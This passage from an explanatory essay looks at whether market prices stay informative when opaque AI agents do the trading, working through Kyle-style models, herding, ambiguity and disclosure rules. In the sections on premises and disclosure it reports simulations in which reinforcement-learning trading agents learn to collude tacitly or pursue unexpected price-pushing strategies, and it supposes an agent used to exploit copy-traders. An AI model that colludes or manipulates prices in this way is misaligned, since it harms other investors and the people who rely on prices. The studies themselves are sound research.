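The United States has moved the other way in its guidance to banks. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models with SR 26-2, which calls generative and agentic AI novel and rapidly evolving and excludes both. Banks must therefore rely on broader risk rules for their agents. Brokers must still store electronic records so that any alteration leaves a trace. These rules cover the firm's books, but Ren and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep. British guidance does cover AI models that inform a bank's business decisions, and Canadian guidance will from May 2027.

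In a February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by small investors, India's securities regulator, SEBI, calls an algorithm a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and replicable, and a "black box" if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. LLM agents don't fit neatly into either category, because a customer may have written every instruction herself and still be unable to reproduce the agent's orders.

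None of the rules in the survey prescribes a format for agents' records or a method for examiners to test an agent's explanation of its own decisions. Even rules that filled both gaps might do little for most people who use prices as evidence, because the records would go to firms and their supervisors.

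## Why prices can inform without anyone knowing the traders' reasons

Most people who use prices as evidence have never seen a trader's records, whether the trader was a person or a program. Economists have long argued that they don't need to. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) imagines that tin has become scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. The price rises, and firms that use tin use less of it. They don't need to know which happened, and Hayek thought it "very significant that it does not matter".

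Only a few people have to know the cause. They buy tin for the new use or look for other supplies, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared a producer in this position to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

These producers have an easier problem than someone who treats the price as evidence about the world. A cannery only needs to know how much tin costs compared with aluminium, which it can read from the prices. Even if tin rose because a speculator wrongly expected a war and filled a warehouse with it, the metal is harder to get this month, and the cannery is right to economise. An insurer trying to infer from the price whether a particular mine has flooded has to judge how likely a flood is compared with the new use or the speculator's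 mistake, since any of them would explain the rise.

People who read share prices are usually in the insurer's position. A noise trader who spends her salary on shares in the drug company makes them slightly more expensive for the next buyer, but she doesn't make the regulator more likely to approve the drug. Hayek's example therefore supports acting on a price without knowing its cause when the right action depends only on the price. Inferring a fact from the price also requires some account of who trades and how.

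### A market maker who sees only the total

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the best-known account. Suppose an asset's fundamental value, v, follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. One informed trader, whom Kyle calls the insider, knows v exactly and chooses how many shares, x, to buy. A negative x is a sale. Noise traders together buy a random number of shares, u, which is independent of v and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000.

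The market makers see only the total, y = x + u, and set a single price equal to their best estimate of v given that total. Competition between them keeps their expected profit at zero. The insider has to place his order before he knows the price or the noise traders' orders.

Each side's best rule depends on the other side's. Suppose the insider expects the price to be 100 + λy, where λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. The noise orders average zero, so he expects to pay 100 + λx per share, and his expected profit is:

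(v − 100 − λx) × x

If he buys more, he earns the margin on more shares, but he also raises the price he pays for all of them. His profit is greatest when he buys x = (v − 100) / (2λ) shares, which is β = 1/(2λ) shares for every dollar by which the asset's value v exceeds $100.

The market makers expect him to do this, and they calculate how much a total order of a given size should change their estimate of v. That is the covariance of v with the total, divided by the variance of the total:

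λ = 10²β / (10²β² + 1,000²)

Only one positive pair of numbers satisfies both equations. The insider buys 100 shares per dollar of mispricing, and each share in the total moves the price by $0.005.

If the asset is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares and the price averages $105. On a given day, the price can be far from that average. If noise traders happen to sell 1,500 shares, the net order is −500 shares and the price is $97.50, which is further from the asset's true value than the starting price of $100.

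Even so, the price is informative on average. The insider's orders have a standard deviation of 100 × 10 = 1,000 shares, the same as the noise traders' orders, so half of the variance in the total comes from information. Kyle leaves out the next calculation, but the lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* include it:

Var(v | p) = Var(v) − Cov(v, y)² / Var(y) = 100 − 10,000² / 2,000,000 = 50

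The price removes half of the uncertainty, and the market makers never find out which orders came from the insider.

More noise trading would not make this price less informative. If the noise doubled to 2,000 shares, the insider could hide larger orders in it. He would buy 200 shares per dollar of mispricing, each share would move the price half as much, and the price would still remove half the uncertainty. Kyle notes that this would not hold if the insider disliked risk.

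Kyle proved that these rules are the only equilibrium in which both sides use straight-line rules. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, proved that no other equilibrium exists. Their proof depends on the normal distributions. They cite earlier work in which the asset has only two possible values, like the drug company's shares, and the pricing rule is strongly curved. The figure of one half is therefore a result about one kind of market.

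Repeated trading brings more of the information into the price. Kyle's insider spreads his orders over many rounds to avoid revealing his information too soon, but as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, the price at the end of trading comes to reflect everything he knows. The textbook chapter *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes the same convergence in the Glosten–Milgrom model, which is behind the drug company example. If approval is coming and one trader in five is informed, a typical run of 100 orders contains 20 more purchases than sales. The price is then within a cent of $20, even though the market maker still can't tell whether any particular buyer was informed.

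The market makers in these models know how variable the asset's value is, how much noise trading to expect and how strongly the insider responds to a mispricing. In Kyle's words, they "impute a trading strategy to the insider" without observing it. They don't need to know the reason for each order because they already know how orders map to prices.

### Several informed traders

The price is more informative when several traders know v. A lone insider limits his order to keep the price from rising against him. When he has rivals, they bear much of the cost of a higher price, so he has less reason to hold back. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) shows that with N equally informed competitors, the price removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same market.

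| Informed traders | Average price if the asset is worth $110 | Uncertainty removed | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.00 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 2 | $106.67 | 67% | $2,357 |
| 4 | $108.00 | 80% | $1,000 |
| 9 | $109.00 | 90% | $333 |

Real traders rarely know an asset's value exactly. Dridi and Germain also cover N traders who each see the value with an independent error. If the variance of that error is r times the variance of the value, the price removes N/(N + 1 + 2r) of the uncertainty. With r = 1, each trader's research removes 50% of his own uncertainty. The price removes only 25% when there is one trader, but 57% when there are four, which is more than any of them could learn from research alone. The price aggregates the traders' information, again without any exchange of reasons.

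### Why traders need some doubt about motives

The models so far show only that prices can be informative even when traders' motives are hidden. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the stronger result that if everyone knew all trade was driven by private information, nobody would trade.

Their example of two people considering a bet carries over easily to the drug company. Ann will win $1 from Ben if the regulator approves the drug and pay him $1 if it refuses. The drug's trial had one of five results, and both of them know how likely each combination of result and decision is:

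| Trial result | Approval follows | Refusal follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann and Ben each have a contact who gives a partial answer. Ann's contact can distinguish "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5". Ben's can distinguish "1", "2 or 3" and "4 or 5". Each knows which answers the other's contact can give.

The result is 3. Ann hears that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks approval is twice as likely as refusal. Ben hears that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks refusal is twice as likely as approval. Each therefore seems to have a good bet.

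But Ann should consider when Ben would agree to the bet. If the result were 4, he would have heard "4 or 5". He would know that Ann would refuse if it were 5, because her contact would have told her and refusal would be four times as likely as approval. So she would accept only if the result were 4. Approval would then be three times as likely as refusal, and Ben should decline. If Ben agrees, Ann can therefore rule out 4, which leaves 3, where the odds are even. Ben can rule out 2 by the same reasoning. When both are willing to bet, each can infer that the bet is worth nothing, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

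The general theorem shows that, under three conditions, new private information can't lead to a trade that anybody strictly prefers to no trade, and traders who dislike risk don't trade at all. First, traders must already have made every exchange that suits them for other reasons, such as insurance or a need for cash. Second, they must agree about how to interpret evidence, even if they started with different opinions. Third, it must be common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that all of them know it, all know that the others know it, and so on.

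People do trade, so at least one condition must fail in real markets. Noise traders are the usual explanation. The market maker sells to the specialist in drug trials because it can't rule out that she is just investing her salary. If she had to announce her true reason first, it would immediately quote $20. The price would be perfectly informative that day, but she would have earned nothing from her research and would have little reason to do any more.

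Some doubt about each order is necessary for trade, but the theorem doesn't imply that more opacity is always better. Vives describes a version of Kyle's model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the insider must publish each trade before the next round, much as American company insiders must report theirs. The insider responds by adding random purchases and sales to his orders so that the published trades don't reveal everything he knows. Disclosure still makes prices more informative and the market more liquid, and it reduces the insider's profits.

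Milgrom and Stokey also proved a result that supports the case for opaque traders more directly. If markets are open both before and after traders receive their private information, then under much the same conditions as in the earlier result, the change in relative prices contains everything a reader can use. She can interpret it without knowing any trader's tastes, wealth or initial opinions. For example, suppose a contract that pays $1 on approval rises from 50 to 60 cents, while one that pays $1 on refusal falls from 50 to 40 cents. The ratio of the approval price to the refusal price has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the news was 1.5 times as likely to arrive before an approval as before a refusal. A sceptic who had put the odds of approval at 1 to 4 multiplies them by 1.5 and gets 3 to 8, a probability of about 27%.

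The sceptic needs only the prices from before and after the news, and no information about the traders. However, this market has no noise traders, and every trader in it reasons perfectly. In Kyle's market, some or all of the same ten-cent rise could be noise, so she would also need to know how much of a typical price change is noise.

### Two funds that send the same orders

In the drug company example, the same orders led to the same price whether or not anyone could explain them. The same is true in Kyle's market. Suppose the insider is a fund run by people in one copy of the market and a fund run by an opaque AI agent in another. If each fund discovers that the asset is worth $110 and buys 1,000 shares, and noise traders sell 400 shares in each market, net purchases are 600 shares and the price is $103 in both.

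This holds as long as market makers respond to both funds' orders alike, which they can hardly avoid on an anonymous exchange. If they could recognise the AI fund's order and believed that such agents buy at random, they would leave the order out of their estimate, and the price would no longer reflect what the fund had discovered. Opacity would then have made the price less informative because of what others inferred from it, even though the fund traded well.

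Opacity can also affect which mistakes people detect and correct. Suppose both funds misread a report and buy 1,000 shares of an asset worth $90, making the two prices equally wrong that afternoon. At the human fund, a colleague asks why they bought, spots the error and sells the shares the next morning. The AI fund's owner might find it by rerunning the agent without the report, but she has to suspect the report first. The funds' orders, and so the prices, differ from the second day on.

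The remaining difference between the funds is how stable their behaviour is. The market makers' price impact of $0.005 per share is correct for an insider who buys 100 shares per dollar of mispricing. If a software vendor updates the AI fund's model and the agent starts buying only 50 per dollar, an asset worth $110 will trade at $102.50 on average instead of $105. The human fund could also change how it trades, but someone there would probably know.

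The thought experiment assumes that the two funds send the same orders. It rules out the idea that a price needs reasons behind it to be informative, but it can't show that AI agents will trade like the people they replace.

### Five premises

The case for trusting prices set by opaque traders therefore depends on how the traders behave and on what readers know about that behaviour. It has five premises:

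1. Traders profit from what they know, so their orders move the price towards fundamental value.
2. Their errors are largely independent, so the errors mostly cancel out in the total.
3. Informed traders compete, so none of them can gain much by holding back.
4. Someone still pays to find things out, so there is knowledge for the price to reflect.
5. Readers know the price mapping, so they can work back from the price to the value.

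If all five hold, readers can learn about fundamental value from the price. None of them requires anyone to know why a particular trader bought or sold, and any of them could fail in a market with only human traders.

Traders might not profit from what they know if their goals have little to do with fundamental value, or if they find a better way to make money. Vives cites models in which an uninformed trader poses as an informed one, buys until others follow and then sells to them. A learning agent may also learn a strategy its designers didn't expect. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) used reinforcement-learning agents as both the informed trader and the market makers in a many-round version of Kyle's market. When the agents could use only linear strategies, the price gradually approached fundamental value, as Kyle's theory predicts. When they used a more flexible neural network, the informed trader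 kept pushing the price towards the lowest level the simulation allowed, whatever the starting price. This may have happened because the market makers learned badly, rather than because the strategy would work on an exchange. Still, the experiment shows that putting learning agents into Kyle's market is not enough to get Kyle's result.

Not every trader needs useful knowledge, because those without it can serve as the noise. Galanis cites a 2024 study of real prediction markets by Bossaerts and colleagues, who identified informed traders purely from how they traded. These traders were a small minority, but markets that included them produced better forecasts.

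Agents' errors would not be independent if many of them misread the same evidence in the same way. If 100 traders each have an error as variable as the value itself, the price removes 97% of the uncertainty about the value when the errors are independent, but at most half when they are identical, and adding more traders doesn't raise that limit. Noise traders' orders also have to be independent of the value. Lambert (2018) gives an extreme example in which their orders always exactly offset the informed trader's, so the total is always zero and the price reveals nothing.

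Competition fails if informed traders hold back together. If four traders acted as one, the share of uncertainty removed would fall from 80% to 50%. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in simulations that reinforcement-learning traders can learn to hold back together without communicating, and that this makes prices less informative. Traders can also hold back without colluding. Vives describes a model in which each trader has a different piece of information and waits for the others to reveal theirs by trading first.

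Traders would stop paying for research if it cost more than it earned. Kyle's insider gets his information for free, but suppose it cost each trader $1,500. Two informed traders would earn about $2,357 each, but a third would reduce everyone's earnings to about $1,443, which is less than the research cost. Only two traders would therefore become informed, and the price would remove 67% of the uncertainty. Competition makes the price more informative for a given number of informed traders, but it also reduces how much each can afford to spend on research.

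Readers would be unable to follow the price mapping if it changed faster than they could learn it. Kyle assumes that his market makers know the insider's strategy, but in a 2023 version of their study, Dou and colleagues used a market maker that had to learn from experience. It recorded past order totals and what the asset turned out to be worth each time, then based its prices on the statistical relation between them. Its pricing rule ended up close to the one it would have used if it had fully understood the AI traders' behavior, including their collusion.

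This is good evidence that a market maker can learn the mapping without knowing the traders' reasons, even when they depart from textbook strategies. But the simulated market maker had the asset's true value for every past round, and the AI traders' strategies eventually stabilized. On a stock exchange, fundamental value may take years to become clear, and by then firms may have replaced the agents whose orders produced the price.

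## What a reader can infer when the source of a price move is unknown

The market maker in the drug company example knows that one in five of its customers is informed, but not which ones. Kyle's market makers similarly know how much noise trading to expect. Banerjee and Green (2015), in *Signal or noise?*, consider this unrealistic. They doubt that traders who are unsure what an asset is worth would know for certain whether other traders are informed.

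Suppose the drug company's market maker no longer knows what share of its customers are informed. It now thinks it equally likely that two in five are informed or that none are. The average is still one in five, so the first purchase still moves the price from $15 to $16. But the price no longer depends only on purchases minus sales. Informed traders tend to produce one-sided runs, so five purchases in a row raise the chance that they are present to 73% and the price to $18.55. Fifteen purchases and ten sales also come to five net purchases, but they look much more like uninformed trading, so that chance falls to 32% and the price is only $16.57. When the market maker knew the share of informed traders, both sequences led to $18.84.

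The quote is still the best estimate of the share's value, because the market maker has allowed for its own uncertainty. The price is harder to interpret when nobody with enough money makes this adjustment, or when those who make it use the wrong probabilities.

### Why a larger move can be weaker evidence

Suppose a share price can move for one of two reasons, which a reader considers equally likely before seeing the price. Moves caused by informed traders equal the change in fundamental value and have a standard deviation of $4. Moves caused by uninformed traders are unrelated to value and have a standard deviation of $12. Both kinds of move are normally distributed around zero.

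When the price rises by $4, the reader uses the heights of the two bell curves at $4 to compare how readily each cause produces a move of that size. The heights are 0.0605 for informed moves and 0.0314 for uninformed ones, so the odds are about 1.9 to 1 that informed traders caused the rise, a probability of 66%. The expected gain in value is 66% of $4, or about $2.63.

If the price rises by $12 instead, the rise is three times the standard deviation of moves caused by informed traders. The heights are now 0.0011 and 0.0202, so the probability that informed traders caused the rise is only 5%. The expected gain is about $0.63.

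For a move of m dollars, the odds that informed traders caused it are 3 × e^(−m²/36). The table also shows how much of the variance in the change in value remains after the reader sees the move. The variance beforehand was 16, assuming that value is equally variable whether or not the price reflects it.

| Rise in price | Chance that informed traders caused it | Expected gain in value | Remaining variance |
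|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 73% | $1.46 | 5.1 |
| $4 | 66% | $2.63 | 9.1 |
| $6 | 52% | $3.15 | 16.6 |
| $8 | 34% | $2.69 | 24.9 |
| $12 | 5% | $0.63 | 22.3 |

A larger price move would mean a larger gain if it were informed, but it is less likely to be informed. Beyond a rise of about $6, the second effect outweighs the first. After a rise of $12, the reader is more uncertain than before she saw the price, because she must now consider a small chance of a very large gain.

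Averaged over all possible moves, the price removes about 23% of the reader's uncertainty. If every move came with a truthful label naming its cause, the price would remove 50%. Not knowing the source therefore more than halves what she can learn, even though she knows every probability exactly.

This pattern depends on uninformed moves tending to be larger than informed ones. If the two standard deviations were swapped, a $12 rise would be 95% likely to be informed and would imply a gain of about $11.40. If they were equal, the size of a move would not help her identify its source, and she should expect half of any move to be real. Nobody has yet measured which case fits markets with many AI agents.

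A trader who knew these figures would also sell during the $12 rise, and with enough money she could push the price down until only about 63 cents of the rise remained. The example therefore describes a market where such traders are short of money or unwilling to take the risk.

### Traders who doubt one another

In Banerjee and Green's model, one group of traders has a signal about the next dividend. The group is either informed, with a real signal, or made up of noise traders who mistake a worthless signal for a real one. Everyone else knows only the probability, π, that the group is informed. Real and worthless signals are equally variable, so in the basic model the size of a trade doesn't help anyone guess its source.

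Let x be the rise in the dividend that the signal would imply if it were real. The other traders expect a rise of πx, and the variance that remains is:

πσ²(1 − λ) + (1 − π)σ² + π(1 − π)x²

Here σ² is the variance of the dividend, and λ is the share of it that a real signal removes. The last term comes from doubt about the other traders, and it grows with the square of the change the signal implies. If σ² is 16, λ is 0.75 and π is one half, a signal implying a rise of $4 leaves a variance of 14. A signal implying a rise of $8 leaves a variance of 26, which is higher than the original 16.

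Traders who dislike risk pay less for an uncertain asset, so the price responds unevenly to news. Bad news lowers the price both by reducing the expected dividend and by adding uncertainty. Good news raises the expected dividend, but the added uncertainty offsets part of the price gain. If traders dislike risk enough, better news can lower the price. Two different signals can then produce the same price, as with the bank that might be rescued, and someone who sees only the price can't tell which signal occurred. The traders in the model can tell because they also see how many shares the other group is buying.

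In Banerjee and Green's illustrative example, lowering π from 1 to one half raises the asset's expected excess return over the risk-free rate from 7.5% to 10%, and its volatility from 22% to 30%. These figures aren't estimates from market data, but they suggest that doubt about other traders could affect what a company pays to raise money as well as what people learn from its share price.

*Trading under uncertainty about other market participants* (Papadimitriou, 2023) models traders who are unsure of the ratio of informed to noise traders. The result is close to that of the worked example. Extreme news makes traders less certain of both the asset's value and who is in the market, and it makes the price less informative.

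Doubt about other traders can also lead people to ignore what they know. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, find that herding, in which traders follow the trend in past trades, depends on how many things are uncertain. Suppose a trader has mildly bad news about the drug company and sees a run of purchases. If the only uncertainty is whether the news is good or bad, the price has already risen to reflect those purchases. Her own news still makes the share look overpriced, so she sells.

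Now suppose the market maker isn't sure that there is any news at all. It treats some of the purchases as noise and raises the price only a little. The trader knows that there is news, so she thinks the purchases justify a higher price, and she may buy even if her own information is unfavorable. This need not distort the price much, because the market maker knows that herding is possible and gives less weight to trades while it lasts. But if the quality of traders' information is uncertain too, herding can badly misprice the asset for a while, because a poorly informed crowd that buys together looks much like a well-informed one. Opaque AI agents would probably add most to the uncertainty about information quality, since even their owners may not know how good the agents' information is.

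Another problem is that people may change what they do when they know others are watching, and some can do this more easily than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this outside finance. In its model, each person has a "natural action", which they would take if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can exaggerate it. For example, if coaching added ten points to every pupil's mark on a school test, a university could subtract ten to recover the original marks. But if coaching adds twenty points for some pupils and none for others, a pupil with a mark of 75 might have scored either 75 or 55 without it. As the stakes rise, marks become more informative about pupils' ability to game the test and less informative about their knowledge of the subject.

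Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), finds that information improves as people's gaming abilities become more alike, provided that those who do well without gaming are at least as good at it as others. It also shows that a decision-maker can do better by committing to rely on the data less than would otherwise seem best, because people then have less reason to game it.

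Neither paper models trading, but the argument applies when a price affects a decision. If a regulator acts whenever a bank's share price falls below some level, anyone with a stake in that decision has a reason to move the price. Agents that learn by trial and error may differ widely in how much it costs them to move it. The regulator could allow for a uniform distortion, but would have trouble allowing for one that depended on which agents were trading that day.

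### When a reader can't put a number on her doubt

A reader who knows that a price move has an even chance of being informed can calculate how far to revise her estimate of the asset's value. With a new kind of trader, she may have no basis for choosing 50% over 10% or 90%. Economists call this ambiguity. *Opaque Trading, Disclosure, and Asset Prices* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2014) applies it to mutual funds that can't assign probabilities to the strategies of hedge funds. Banerjee and Green describe the mutual funds in this model as effectively unsure how much risk the hedge funds will tolerate. A large purchase could then reflect either strong news or a buyer's high tolerance for risk. Easley and colleagues find that this ambiguity limits what the mutual funds can infer from prices and makes market outcomes worse.

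In the worked example, if the reader knows only that the prior chance of an informed move is between 10% and 90%, a $4 rise implies a gain in value of anywhere from $0.70 to $3.78. A cautious trader might buy only if the price were below her lowest estimate of the share's value and sell only if it were above her highest. At prices in between she would not trade, so the price would not reflect her own information.

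Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show how caution of this kind can stop a market from pooling information that its traders already have. In their example, a contract pays 1 if Britain votes to leave the European Union and 0 if it votes to stay or the referendum is cancelled. The first trader knows only whether the referendum has been cancelled, and the second knows only whether the result is a vote to stay. The true outcome is a vote to leave, which they could work out by combining what they know. They take turns announcing a price, and each is paid according to how much more accurate their price is than the previous one.

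The market maker sets the starting price at 0. If the first trader has a precise probability in mind, she announces a price above 0 because she knows the vote is going ahead. The second trader infers from her price that the vote is going ahead. He already knows that the result isn't a vote to stay, so he announces a price of 1, which is correct.

Now suppose the first trader has a range of probabilities for a vote to leave, including zero, and judges each choice by its worst case. She repeats 0 because that guarantees she loses nothing, while any other price would lose money under her most pessimistic belief. She would also have said 0 if the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing. He repeats 0 for similar reasons, and the price stays at 0 although the contract is worth 1. In this example, any starting price above 0 would have avoided the problem.

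Galanis and colleagues prove that no contract avoids such failures for every division of knowledge among traders. In their laboratory markets for ordinary contracts, people with imprecise beliefs pooled information significantly worse than people with precise beliefs, and the starting price affected the outcome. Neither problem appeared with contracts designed to withstand ambiguity. But the designer has to know how information is divided among the traders to choose such a contract.

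In Galanis and colleagues' study, the ambiguity is about the event, whereas in Easley and colleagues' model it is about other traders. A market with many opaque agents could have both. Galanis and colleagues also mention a real prediction market that gave Leave a 15% chance just before the Brexit referendum, while polls were almost evenly split. This fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

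### Learning the mapping from results

These models all concern what a reader can infer before she has a record of past prices and outcomes. With a long enough record, she can estimate directly how prices relate to outcomes. In *Opaque Price Control and Algorithmic Authority in Financial Markets*, Frimpong and Mamuti (2026) use the term "rational opacity" for a market whose prices process information efficiently in ways people can't follow. They see this as a loss of human authority over what counts as knowledge. Their argument is conceptual and includes no data. If such prices are efficient, people lose the explanation for each price but can still learn what a price of a given size usually means.

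Users of prediction markets already judge prices by their track record. To check whether a price of 70 cents means a 70% chance, they collect past contracts that traded at 70 cents and count how many paid out. With a little over 300 unrelated contracts, they can estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points.

Galanis and colleagues cite similar comparisons between markets and other forecasts. A 2008 study by Berg and others compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result than the poll 74% of the time. At Google, Ford and a third company, internal prediction markets had mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of experts' forecasts. More recently, Diercks and colleagues (2026) found that prices on the exchange Kalshi predicted US inflation and output figures at least as accurately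 as professional forecasters. All of these comparisons could have been made even if the traders had been opaque programs.

The reader also has to fit the right curve to her record of past moves and changes in value. In the worked example, a straight line would predict a ten-cent change in value for every dollar of price movement. She would then expect a gain of $0.40 after a rise of $4, when the right figure is $2.63. After a rise of $12 she would expect $1.20, about twice the right figure. The straight line removes only 5% of her uncertainty, compared with 23% for the correct curve. Sorting past moves by size would solve this, but it takes more data. To estimate the average gain to within 50 cents, she would need about 145 past rises with known outcomes for moves of around $4, and about 360 for moves of around $12.

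AI agents may not make good use of a record if they receive it as text. Galanis gave agents written summaries of which factors had affected information pooling and profits in his first 1,772 markets, then ran 1,728 more. The agents did no better at pooling information. But the summaries were qualitative, so this result is weak evidence about a program that fits a curve to prices and outcomes, as Dou and colleagues' simulated market maker did successfully.

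### When the record runs out or goes out of date

A reader needs many outcomes to learn from them, and some important prices have very few. The comparison with 964 polls covers only five elections, so a few unusual races could change the answer. A referendum on leaving the European Union had no close precedent. Long-term company earnings fall in between. If one company produced a relevant price move and a known outcome every quarter, collecting 145 such pairs would take about 36 years. A researcher can collect them faster by pooling many companies, but only if the same mapping applies to all of them.

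The relation between price moves and information can also change when different traders arrive. In Banerjee and Green's model, uninformed traders learn about the others by comparing each signal with the dividend that follows. If the other traders' type never changes, the uninformed traders eventually learn it. But if the type can change between periods, they never become sure, because past results may reflect traders who have left. With a 25% chance of a change each period, the probability they assign to the next signal being real always stays between 25% and 75%.

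Suppose the prior chance of an informed move in the worked example falls from 50% to 10%. A $4 rise now implies an expected gain of $0.70, but a reader who relies on her old record will still expect $2.63. She could notice the change after about 17 more rises of that size, once she knew what the share turned out to be worth each time.

The reader might not have to wait for dividends to notice a change, because uninformed moves are larger and would make the price more volatile. The typical move would grow from about $8.90 to $11.50, which she could detect after roughly 60 moves of any size, though she couldn't be sure what had caused the increase. If real and worthless signals were equally variable, as in Banerjee and Green's basic model, she would have no warning until the dividends arrived.

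Human traders usually come and go gradually, so their recent track record remains a fair guide for some time, but a vendor can change the model behind thousands of AI agents in a day. Galanis notes that AI companies update their models almost quarterly. If agents switch to a new model every three months and fundamental value takes a year to become clear, a reader has no resolved outcomes from the agents now trading. For contracts that settle within days, the reader could build a useful record between updates.

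If the vendor sells access to the new model, she could partly make up for a missing record by giving the old and new versions the same news and comparing their orders. The test would lack the private data and instructions that owners give their agents, but it could show her that the old record no longer applies.

### Publishing the trades

A regulator could try to make price moves easier to interpret by requiring traders to disclose what they do. The main theoretical result comes from the 2001 model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine, in which the insider from Kyle's model must publish each trade before the next round.

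The informed trader adds random purchases or sales in every round except the last, when he has no future advantage to protect. If he simply bought a fixed number of shares per dollar of mispricing, everyone could work out the asset's value from his first published trade, and he would have no advantage in the second round. That can't be an equilibrium, because if the market believed his published trades completely, he could publish a misleading one and make a very large profit by trading against the resulting price.

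In the earlier market, value has a standard deviation of $10 and noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares per round. If trading lasts two rounds, the insider buys about 71 shares per dollar of mispricing in the first round and adds a random number of shares with a standard deviation of about 707. This deliberate noise makes up half the variance of his first order.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
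|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed by the first round of trading | 31% | 25% |
| Uncertainty removed once he publishes the first trade | n/a | 50% |
| Uncertainty removed by the end of the second round | 65% | 75% |
| Insider's expected profit | $8,776 | $7,071 |

The first price is less informative with disclosure, because the insider's random orders add to the noise in the total. Without disclosure he would buy slightly fewer shares per dollar of mispricing, about 67, but would place no random orders. Publication more than makes up for the extra noise. The insider earns about 19% less with disclosure, so he might do less research if he had to pay for it.

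Market participants in this model also know that the person publishing is informed and how his orders depend on the mispricing. If an opaque AI agent's trade were published, readers would see the exact number of shares but might not know whether the agent was informed. Truthful labels for informed and uninformed moves would be more useful, since they would raise the share of uncertainty removed in the worked example from 23% to 50%. But an informed trader would want his moves labeled uninformed, and an agent's owner may not know which label is correct.

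There is evidence that traders with private information seek secrecy. US rules require large investment managers to publish their share holdings every quarter, but they can ask to delay publishing some of them. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, found that these confidential holdings performed better than others for up to twelve months and were disproportionately in companies where private information was likely to matter. This suggests that disclosure without exceptions would affect some of the best-informed trades. It doesn't show whether prices would become more informative, because managers might respond by trading differently or doing less research.

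In Frankel and Kartik's model, showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed, because people then have more at stake and manipulate their actions more. For example, if thousands of small investors copied an AI agent's published trades, its owner could profit by having it buy a share, waiting for the copiers to raise the price and then selling.

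Vendors could instead publish the dates they update the models behind trading agents. These dates wouldn't reveal anyone's trades, so traders would have no reason to add noise to their orders. Readers would know when to stop trusting an old record and start a new one.

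## How well AI agents pool private information and value assets

Traders often have to infer what others know from each trade as it happens, while an outside observer can learn what prices mean from a record of outcomes. Galanis tested whether language models can make these inferences when each has only part of the answer. Other experimenters removed the private information, so that every agent had what it needed to value an asset, and tested whether the agents would price it correctly.

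### A market that pays for accurate prices

In Galanis's markets, a contract pays £1 if a company's profits exceed a target and nothing if they don't. Three agents with £1,000 each take turns to trade it. There are no noise traders. An automated market maker accepts every order and sets the price with a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If there are y "Yes" shares and n "No" shares outstanding, a Yes share costs:

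e^(0.01y) / (e^(0.01y) + e^(0.01n))

Under this formula, an agent that moves the price from p to q makes 100 × ln(q/p) pounds if the answer is Yes and 100 × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) pounds if it is No, so one of the two amounts is always a loss.

Suppose the price is 50p and an agent thinks the chance of Yes is 75%. If it buys until the price reaches 75p, it will gain about £41 or lose £69, for an expected profit of £13. If it continues to 90p, it will gain £59 or lose £161, and the expected profit falls to about £4. If it continues to 95p, it should expect to lose £9. An agent that cares only about the current trade does best by stopping at its own estimate, so others can read the last agent's estimate from the price. The market maker pays for this information, losing about £69 in total if the price starts at 50p and ends at the right answer, however many trades there were.

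Even a market like this can fail to combine what its traders know. For example, two traders might each see one of two fair coins, with a contract that pays £1 if the coins match. Together they know whether it will pay, but each alone puts the chance at 50%, whatever their own coin shows. The price therefore stays at 50p, and neither learns anything from it.

The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that rational traders will always pool their information if the contract they trade is what he calls separable. A contract is not separable if, for some set of beliefs and some price, every trader's estimate equals the price in every situation they consider possible, even though the contract is worth something else in at least one of them. The price of a separable contract approaches its true value in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader would gain by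 changing only their own. This holds whatever the starting price and however much traders care about future profits.

All four contracts in Galanis's experiment are separable, so in theory perfectly rational agents would price all of them correctly. The theorem behind this assumes unlimited rounds of trading, while his markets lasted three, six or nine. But three rounds are enough if every agent sets the price at its own estimate and all of them know this.

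### An unchanged price as a clue

Each contract's value depends on three signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. Galanis told every agent the payout rule, the odds and which agent would see which signals. The four versions differ in how much an agent must infer from the others' trades.

| Version | Contract pays if | Each agent sees | Actual signals | Ideal price after each agent trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
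| Easy | at least two signals are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 75p, £1, £1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, No | 25p, 50p, 0 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 25p, 50p, £1 |
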